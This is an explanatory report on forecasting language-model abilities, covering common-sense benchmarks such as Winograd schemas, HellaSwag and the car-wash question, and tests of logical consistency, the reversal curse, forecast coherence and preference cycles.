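In several cases, models gained an ability that a forecaster or critic had treated as out of reach. Examples include the pushed table, many of Marcus's prompts, and Word in Context. Most of these forecasts relied on a failure by the best model of the time or on a flat stretch of a curve. The worked example of two tasks with different thresholds showed that a flat stretch gives almost no information about where performance will start to rise.

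There are fewer cases in which an expected ability failed to appear. GPT-4 scored below Finnveden's curves on pronouns and on reading with arithmetic, but it did have those abilities. A clearer failed prediction was about a model rather than an ability. A commenter on *Predictions for GPT-N* predicted that a company other than OpenAI would release a text model with one to five trillion parameters before the end of 2020 and sell access to it, but no company did.

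AI systems gained abstract reasoning and agency through methods that the pessimistic forecasts had left out. The same may be true of memory, which developers have mostly supplied through stored notes rather than the continuous training that Gwern expected. A forecast that "GPT-N will never plan" can be right about the bare model and still mislead a company that wants to know whether it will be able to buy a system that plans. To be useful, forecasters need to specify whether they mean a pretrained model alone or any system built around one.

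### Famous cases and the case for extrapolation

People remember some forecasts much better than others, and this distorts the record. Suppose 100 experts each name an ability they think AI won't have within three years, and 30 turn out to be wrong. If people retell half of the wrong forecasts, because they are funny, and a tenth of the right ones, 15 wrong forecasts and 7 right ones will circulate. Someone who knows only the famous cases will conclude that experts are wrong about two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

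Hindsight adds to the problem. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that the consensus in May 2020 was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, and that half a year later researchers were scrambling to explain how they had predicted its success all along. Such claims shouldn't count unless someone can produce the original, dated forecast.

With those cautions, extrapolation has the better record on average benchmark scores. Finnveden published his curves before two later models came out, and his extrapolated average held for both. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested the approach more widely by using earlier results to forecast later ones. More than half of the individual tasks fell within 10% of the forecast, but some, especially multiple-choice tasks, were much further off. By contrast, LeCun's prediction of "never" appears to have failed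 within a few years.

This isn't enough to show that trends beat experts in general. LeCun and Marcus are two people, known partly for their scepticism, and their claims were about understanding, which is harder to forecast than a score on an existing test. It would be fairer to put the same dated questions to a large panel, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, and compare all the answers with a trend line. Trend lines have also seriously failed, by missing the faster progress that reasoning models brought.

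Extrapolation also depends on judgement. Finnveden had the same eight models and published scores to work with as *Predictions for GPT-N*. He did better largely because he understood how OpenAI had trained the models and chose his axis accordingly.

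## Common sense

Common sense is the knowledge about everyday objects, people, time and purposes that speakers leave unsaid, and the inferences people draw from it. If a colleague says she has locked her keys in her car, a listener with common sense understands that she can't drive home and may want a locksmith. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is factual recall, not common sense, because nobody could work it out from everyday experience. Concluding that Rex is a mammal because all dogs are mammals and Rex is a dog is formal reasoning, which is just as valid for someone who has never seen a dog.

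Scores on common-sense benchmarks have sometimes been easy to forecast, as PaLM's were. But researchers have repeatedly found that models could do well on these tests without much common sense, and have then built harder ones.

### The Winograd schemas

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. A system gets one randomly chosen sentence from each pair and has to identify what the pronoun refers to, so a fixed rule such as "choose the nearest noun" will be right only half the time. The rules also excluded pairs that word associations could solve, such as one in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast.

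*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six systems at a 2016 contest got 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions, and that none did much better than chance. Researchers then began to fine-tune large pretrained language models on questions of this kind. Scores on the standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with around 95% for people.

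Few researchers took this to mean that machines had common sense. One reason was that 37 of the 273 sentences broke the rules because simple word statistics could solve them. One of these is about a tree that falls through a roof, and people talk more often of repairing roofs than trees. These sentences can't explain most of the rise, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. Other researchers corrected for lax scoring, leftover clues and knowledge leaked from training data, and found that scores dropped significantly.

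A more serious objection is that the test covers too little. A few hundred sentences barely touch on farming, needlework or what one person thinks another believes. A fine-tuned model might also use the fact that small things fit into large containers when it interprets pronouns, but not when it plans how to pack a box. The designers assumed that because people seem to use common sense to solve these sentences, a machine would need it too. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of those designers, concede that this was a mistake. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever techniques for one narrow problem.

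### Adversarial filtering

Winograd pairs are hard to write, and Davis managed about three an hour. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write 77,000 sentences in the same style, and other workers judged 53,000 of them valid. The team suspected that people who write many questions leave patterns in them without noticing. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A model can match the pleasant word to the thing the monkey likes without knowing anything about toys.

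The team removed such questions with adversarial filtering, in which an algorithm discards or replaces material that an existing model answers too easily. Their version, AfLite, used the language model RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers. It then trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and used each one to predict the answers to the remaining questions. If at least 75% of the predictions for a question were right, the question became a candidate for removal. The algorithm removed up to 500 of the easiest candidates and repeated the process until fewer than 500 qualified. This left 12,282 questions, on which people scored 94% and the best model 79.1%. However, about a third of these questions had lost the twin that originally protected them against fixed rules.

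*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) applies filtering to the wrong answers. In its predecessor, *SWAG* (2018), models had to choose what happens next in a video, given a caption and four possible endings. People scored 88%, and the language model BERT soon passed 86%. *HellaSwag* reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone. A fairly weak language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise its style.

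For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues took passages from video captions and how-to articles, and used a better model, OpenAI's original GPT, to write the wrong endings. In each round of filtering, they trained BERT on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, then replaced the generated endings it easily spotted in the rest of the data with harder ones. People then removed generated endings that seemed realistic. In an item reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, and in one of the wrong ones, she gets into the bath with the dog.

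Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) introduced PIQA, which tests knowledge of physical objects. Inspired by do-it-yourself instructions, workers wrote a goal, a solution and a subtly wrong alternative. In one example, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the choices are to blow into a tin can or a rubbish bag and tie it with a rubber band. Bisk and colleagues also filtered the questions with AfLite, using BERT in place of RoBERTa. BERT then did worst of the three models they tested, although it usually beat GPT on other benchmarks. So the gap between people and models on a newly filtered test partly reflects which model did the filtering.

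SimpleBench is newer and has 213 questions with six options each. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the questions cover space, time and social cues, include some trick questions, and were meant to be easy for people but hard for the models of the time.

### What the rising scores measure

| Test | Guessing | People | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 50% | about 95% | 72.5% (May 2019) | 90.1% (November 2019) |
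| WinoGrande | 50% | 94% | 79.1% (2019) | 87.5% (GPT-4) |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% (BERT-Large) | 92% (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| PIQA | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% (RoBERTa) | 86.4% (Gemma 3 12B) |
| SimpleBench | 17% | 83.7% | 41.7% (o1-preview) | 81.9% (Claude Fable) |

The later models in the WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA rows are from 2023 to 2025, and two of them are fairly small, so the table understates what the best models of 2026 can do. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) describes leading models as near human level on most older common-sense tests, including HellaSwag and PIQA.

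Within a model family, scores have risen gradually with size. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports WinoGrande scores of 69.2% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 80.2% with 70 billion. On a Chinese version of HellaSwag in *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), Qwen2.5 models scored 59% at half a billion parameters and 67% at 7 billion, but only 68% at 32 billion. Neither series shows a threshold, though all the models were already well above chance.

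An audit by Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, casts doubt on what HellaSwag and PIQA measure. When they removed the passage that HellaSwag's endings are supposed to continue, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same on average. Contamination is unlikely to be the main cause, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong. For 18% of the questions, all ten models tested chose the right ending without seeing the passage. They also used a language model to check the questions and found that 85% had a wrong ending containing something utterly implausible, such as a list of car-seat materials that repeated "vinyl" four times. A model can reject such an ending because it is badly written.

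They ran a similar check on PIQA with Gemma 3 12B. Removing the goal lowered its score only from 86.4% to 77.1%, close to RoBERTa's 2019 score with the goal. On WinoGrande, Gemma fell to chance without the sentence, as it should, because nobody can choose between the two names without it. However, Gemma had scored only 59% with the sentence.

SimpleBench therefore offers a more useful comparison between people and the models of 2026. Gemini 3 Pro led it in November 2025 with 76.4%. SimpleBench's introduction gives the top score as Claude Fable's 81.9%, close to the human average of 83.7%. Tabbit, a secondary source, reports that the leaderboard has since added Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%. If so, a model has passed the human baseline, but that baseline comes from only nine people. If individual scores typically vary by 10 points, an average of nine is uncertain by about 3 points either way,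 which is as large as the model's 2.9-point lead.

### Easy questions that strong models miss

In early 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Screenshots of such answers circulate widely, but a model's answers vary between attempts, so a single failure doesn't show how often the model fails.

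The startup Opper asked 53 models the question ten times each, allowing only "walk" or "drive" as an answer. Its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that only five were right every time, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive". Some may have clicked carelessly, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always get such questions right.

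A single question can't measure common sense, because a model biased toward the word "drive" could pass a question with that answer. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three sets of background instructions. All three contained the same reasoning framework, but two embedded it in a longer prompt from a working product. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one of the longer prompts and in 6 of 20 with the other. It answered correctly in all 20 trials with the framework alone, and in all 100 trials of a second batch. The weights were the same throughout, so the failures reflect how the model was prompted as much as what it can do.

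Tang's BrainBench is broader, with 100 questions in 20 categories. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which gives the model more computation before it answers, scored highest at 80.3%. It answered 74% of the questions correctly on every attempt. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. The eight models tested averaged 40% on questions like the car wash one, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock where your boat needs repair.

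Small score differences on this benchmark mean little. Tang reports ten attempts per question, but the published totals of 300 answers per model imply three. At three attempts, a five-question category has 15 answers, each worth 6.7 points. Extended thinking lowered Opus 4.6's score on one category by 20 points, a difference of only three answers. Tang also assumes that people find the questions trivially easy but has no measured human baseline, and the car wash survey suggests that one is needed.

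A larger test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as fuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers and other details that encourage the model to start calculating. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it identified the problem and refused to go ahead in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight of the 12 did so in under 30%. The more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

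These figures are not error rates for ordinary use, because SaliTrap was also adversarially filtered. Wu and colleagues kept requests that had made a strong model fail and rewrote those it handled too easily. The results still help to show why models fail. For four models, the researchers took the cases in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly over 90% of the time.

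From this, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. Their evidence covers only some of the failures. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 again about roughly a quarter of its failures, and in many of the others it may never have noticed a problem. Still, telling a model to check first whether a request was feasible substantially raised the scores of both models they tried it on. This matters to a forecaster because better training or prompting could fix a failure to apply knowledge without a larger model.

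### LeCun's argument from data volume

Yann LeCun, who wrongly predicted that text alone would never teach a model what happens to an object on a pushed table, also argues more generally that text gives models too little experience of the physical world. He compares the data in a model's training text with the data a child sees. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes (TB) at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that visual information reaches the brain at about two megabytes a second, so he calculates that the child has seen roughly 100 TB.

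The arithmetic is roughly right. Sixteen thousand hours is 11 hours a day for four years, or 57.6 million seconds, which at two megabytes a second comes to 115 TB. That is only 1.9 times the model's training text. At one megabyte a second, the child would receive 58 TB, slightly less than the model. If only the number of bytes mattered, a developer could match the child by training on 40 trillion tokens.

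But bytes are a poor measure of usable information. By LeCun's reckoning, an hour spent looking at a blank wall delivers 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as 18,000 books of 130,000 tokens each. The child learns almost nothing from it, because each moment looks like the one before. Text is repetitive too, but its writer has chosen what is worth mentioning. Ge and colleagues found that HellaSwag scores depend on the mixture of text sources as well as the volume. Children born blind receive none of the 100 TB and still acquire common sense through touch, hearing and conversation.

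LeCun's defenders could reply that repetition is useful, because a child who drops a cup a hundred times sees what changes and what stays the same, and can choose what to drop next. This is a better argument, but it depends on what the data contains and on the child's ability to act, so the terabyte comparison doesn't support it.

Bisk and colleagues argue that even an enormous collection of text may leave out common-sense facts, because people rarely write down what everyone knows, for example that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. The car wash failures may not support this argument. Few people write that a car has to be present to be washed, but the models in the SaliTrap experiment could usually state the missing fact when asked about it directly. Text seems to contain many of these facts indirectly, in stories and instructions that would make no sense without them. It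 is a separate question, about multimodal training, whether video teaches models physical facts that text can't.

### One ability or a long list

Common sense could be a single ability that appears once models reach a certain size. Models should then start to get most kinds of everyday question right at around that size. In larger models, the wording of a question should matter little, and researchers should struggle to find new failures. Or common sense could be a long list of separate cases. The average error rate would then fall as models improve, but particular questions would go from wrong to right in no clear order, and sometimes back again. Researchers would keep finding failures, with more effort each time.

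Most of the evidence favours the view that common sense is a list of separate abilities rather than something models gain at a threshold of scale. In BrainBench, GPT-4o scored 87% on questions about exponential growth and zero on questions like the car wash one. Every model always answered ten of the 100 questions correctly, and there were three that no model ever got right. GPT-5's successors did worse than GPT-5 on the car wash question itself, and changing the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0% to 100%. There might still be a threshold among much smaller models, but passing it evidently didn't make the larger ones reliable.

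However, the items on the list aren't independent. In SaliTrap, the models that avoided most traps were also the strongest at reasoning in general. Error rates therefore probably fall together on average, so a forecaster can extrapolate a score on a broad set of everyday questions without being able to predict any single answer.

The list view predicts that larger models will make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't predict a size at which the mistakes stop. Even rare mistakes add up over a long job, as they do over a long answer scored by exact match. If a job involves 50 unchecked judgements and errors are independent, 39% of jobs will contain at least one mistake at an error rate of 1%, and about 5% will at a rate of 0.1%. Common-sense benchmarks with a few hundred questions can barely distinguish those two error rates, and flaws in the questions would probably hide the difference.

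## Logical consistency

Some models in the SaliTrap experiment agreed to impossible requests even though, when asked separately, they could state the fact that made the request impossible. Researchers can test for such inconsistencies even when nobody knows the right answers, which makes logical consistency easier to check than common sense. It is less clear whether consistency improves with scale. Some researchers report that models' preferences become more coherent as models grow, while others report that their errors often become less coherent. These findings can both be right because the researchers measured different things.

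### Four kinds of consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least four properties:

1. Consistency under rewording: the model gives the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing.
2. Non-contradiction: the model never asserts both a claim and its denial.
3. Closure under entailment: if the model asserts some claims and another claim follows from them, it accepts that claim too.
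4. Coherence: the model's probabilities obey the rules of probability (an event and its denial must add up to 1, for example), and its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A model that always answers "yes" gives the same answer however a question is worded, but it will answer "yes" both when asked whether a shop is open and when asked whether it is closed. A model that always answers "I don't know" never contradicts itself, because its answers make no claims.

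Some apparent contradictions come from ambiguity in the question. A traveller can conclude that a flight missing from the timetable doesn't exist, but a doctor shouldn't conclude that a patient has no allergy just because none is on their record. *Not What You Meant* (2026) describes a test of how models read "not" when the prompt leaves its meaning open. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer on all 120 items, so they seem to share a default reading. A researcher with a different reading in mind would mark some of those answers as mistakes.

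### How far accuracy explains consistency

A model that answered every factual question correctly would also be consistent about facts, because true statements never contradict each other. But a consistent model can be wrong. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) includes a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Asked about birthplaces, it would name the same city for everyone, however the question was worded. The baseline was therefore 100% consistent, but its accuracy was 23.1%.

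The study covered 38 types of fact and 328 ways of wording them as sentences with a blank. A model should fill in the same network for "Seinfeld premiered on ___" and "Seinfeld originally aired on ___". BERT-large, a model from 2018, gave the same answer for 61.1% of such pairs and was 48.1% accurate. It was more consistent about facts that it got right under at least one wording (65.2%) than about the rest (48.1%). Larger versions of each model tended to be more accurate and more consistent, though the largest ALBERT model was 12 points more accurate than the smallest and only 2 points more consistent. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) reports that accuracy and consistency rose together when researchers trained RoBERTa models on more text.

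Some of this rise in consistency comes automatically from making fewer mistakes on single questions, for the same reason that exact-match scores climb steeply on long answers. A model that gets each of ten related questions right with an independent probability of 0.95 will get all ten right 60% of the time, and raising that probability to 0.99 raises the figure to 90%. (A few sets with wrong answers may also happen to be consistent.) To show that scale improves consistency beyond this effect, a researcher would have to find that whole sets of answers are right more often than the accuracy on single questions predicts.

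*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) provides data for such a comparison. Gu and Chen wrote 350 simple logic questions and four variants of each. For example, if the original asks whether the ground is wet, one variant asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. They ran the tests in April 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

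| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the last column consistency, but it also depends on accuracy, because a model that was wrong in the same way on all five versions would fail. The variants also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the variant right in 98.7% of cases when the variant only changed the grammar to the passive voice. This fell to 84.6% for double negation and to 72.4% when the variant replaced "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P". So rewording alone causes few errors, and the model's low total is mostly due to errors on particular logical forms.

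In one category, accuracy on individual questions explains nearly all of how often the model got whole sets right. On the 50 sets about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 245 of 250 questions right, or 98%. If its errors were independent, it would get about 90% of the sets entirely right, and it got 92%.

The effect of extra reasoning varied by type of problem. It raised GPT-5.4's score on stacked negations from 50% to 94% but lowered its score on the sets about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. On those sets, the model became too cautious and answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, wrongly every time. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the total score showed almost no effect from reasoning. o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning, did best overall.

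Scale hasn't always helped with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which larger GPT-3-era models were no better, or even worse, at noticing a "not" until developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions. It also finds that models' accuracy still differs dramatically between sentences that negate with a prefix and sentences that express the same negation with "not". Larger models will probably contradict themselves less often as their accuracy rises, but they will probably remain weak at particular logical forms until developers train for them.

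### The reversal curse

A model can learn a fact well and still fail to answer questions whose answers follow from it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts that gave a description before a name, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The 175-billion-parameter model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For another 30 facts, which the training text stated with the name first, the model was right 50% of the time in the trained direction and never in reverse.

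The model had not even partly learned the reverse. Given a description from the second set, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name, at all four sizes tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. A smoother metric such as this probability can sometimes reveal gradual progress that a flat score hides, but here it showed none.

The same models can easily reverse a fact when it is stated in their prompt, so they can draw the inference, but training doesn't store the fact in a form they can use in both directions. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because each training step makes the later words more likely given the earlier ones, but doesn't reward the opposite prediction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which training only on the forward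 facts leaves the reverse association at exactly zero.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities tested, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in the training text, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to discuss private individuals. But Llama models without such training had the same weakness.

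Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare. When they trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, performance on reversed questions improved greatly. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

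A model that can answer in both directions may still not have learned a single fact that it can use both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines models that can do this after training to fill in hidden words. Inside the models, the forward and reverse versions of a fact were far apart, as though they were separate entries. When the training never hid the first item in a fact, models trained with one of the two methods scored 0% on reversal.

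*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test also has to use facts that are reversible. "A poodle is a dog" is not reversible, because a dog may not be a poodle.

When forecasting logical consistency, how a model is trained matters more than how much it is trained. A larger model trained only to predict the next word should still struggle to reverse a rare fact that its training text states in only one direction. If a harness finds the relevant sentence and puts it in the prompt, the same model will probably answer correctly.

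### Checks without an answer key

Consistency tests are most useful when nobody can check whether the answers are correct. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied them to chess, forecasts and legal decisions. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Otherwise at least one forecast is wrong, though the check can't identify which.

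They counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check on forecasts | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its denial add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 improved least on this check, which Fluri and colleagues attribute to the rule's complexity. The scoring may be part of the reason. In the check on an event and its negation, a mismatch of more than 0.2 counts as a strong violation. The Bayes score takes the square root of the mismatch, so a mismatch of just over 0.04 counts as one.

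A prompt that improved GPT-4's results on one consistency check didn't improve them on the others. When GPT-4 was prompted to write out the opposite question before answering, its rate of strong violations on questions about an event and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, though this was a difference of only five questions out of 104.

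Incoherent probabilities are a real fault because a bettor can exploit them for a guaranteed profit. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its denial. At those prices, the forecaster will buy or sell contracts that pay 1 if the claim is true. A bettor sells the forecaster both contracts for 1.10. Exactly one pays out, so the bettor hands over 1.00 and keeps 0.10, which the forecaster loses whether or not the event happens. If the two prices added up to less than 1, the bettor would profit by buying both contracts instead.

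Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use guaranteed profits of this kind as a common score for ten checks. They assume a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, so forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its denial yield a profit of only about 0.01. Any set of forecasts that yields at least that much fails the check. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its denial. GPT-4's 10.9% was measured against a much looser limit, so the two rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent.

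Paleka and colleagues' best check requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal the probability that both A and B happen. Forecasters that did well on it also tended to be accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on the prediction-market questions. Some of this correlation will arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

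A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on denial and rewording, but it fails the check on two events because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Training a model on a few simple checks could similarly teach it to pass them without knowing more, so developers would need a wide range of checks to be confident that better consistency reflects better knowledge.

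Chess suggests that a model may still be inconsistent when it is far better than people. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 such positions and found that Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of these failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and if this trend continued, cutting failures to a thousandth would take between about 2,000 and 480,000 times as much search. They also found up to nine times as many of the larger failures when they looked for them deliberately, so a low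 average rate can be misleading if someone is trying to exploit the system.

### Preferences

Preferences have no right answers, so greater accuracy about facts can't by itself make them consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. A model with cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, could pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the option it started with.

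More capable models, as measured by MMLU scores, had fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest model, the chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%. A model choosing at random between each pair would have a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to prefer outcomes with higher numbers. It predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. They conclude from this that value systems emerge with scale.

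Part of the trend may simply reflect a weakening bias toward whichever option comes first. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option, Llama 3.3 70B showed a weaker bias, and GPT-4o showed little or none. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option would appear indifferent between all options. As this bias weakens, preferences will look more definite and have fewer cycles, even if the model's values haven't changed.

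*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes that each model has a single ranking of options and departs from it only through random noise. If that were so, a model that chose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model in the study broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of options fixed.

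*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) separates a lenient standard, in which every choice agrees with one ranking at least half the time, from a strict one that requires 90%. A model can easily meet the first and fail the second. For example, if it chooses A over C only 60% of the time, it fails the strict standard, but there is no cycle because it still prefers A to C. Failing the strict standard is therefore compatible with the finding by Mazeika and colleagues.

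A model may also rank outcomes consistently but be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. If a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, $20 should be the least they would accept to exchange the first for the second. The models' answers departed from this so much that no single utility function could represent them faithfully.

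A single ranking still predicts simple choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven recent models. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, reached 93.6%, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 93.4%, so size gave no obvious advantage. Larger models should therefore have few outright cycles. Their prices and strengths of preference are less predictable, and a company that lets a model trade on a customer's behalf would need those to be consistent too.

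### Errors that change between attempts

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme seems to show the opposite trend, but it concerns errors. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues gave models the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and divided the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. One measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. A model that gives different wrong answers, with no overall tendency towards any of them, scores close to 1.

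Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Part of the reason is that harder tasks take longer. But even on the same question, attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were much less coherent than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. Yet when the researchers allowed more reasoning on every attempt, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign, rather than a cause, of an attempt going badly.

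Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.20 from bias and 0.20 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.20, with 0.05 from bias and 0.15 from variance. The larger model's answers vary less, but its incoherence is 75% rather than 50%, because bias fell faster than variance. Larger models can therefore be more consistent in the tests by Fluri and colleagues and less coherent by this measure.

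The measure also doesn't test logic, because it only compares answers to the same task. A model could score 0 while consistently giving contradictory answers to two different tasks. The measure is closest to a test of consistency under rewording, but the wording changes little or not at all.

If the trend on hard questions holds, larger models will make fewer mistakes on difficult work, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will vary between attempts, so repeating a task would expose many of them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment. Variation also matters more in jobs with many steps.

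### Whether people meet the standard

Elazar and colleagues note that people rarely change their answer to a factual question when it is reworded. People do find it harder to recall things backwards. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards, for example. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's near-total failure to reverse a fact. People also have trouble with stacked negations. Gu and Chen believe that models have much more trouble with them, but they did not give their questions to people.

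Coherence may not increase with intelligence. Hägele and colleagues describe a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and an intelligent person may look incoherent because they have more goals.

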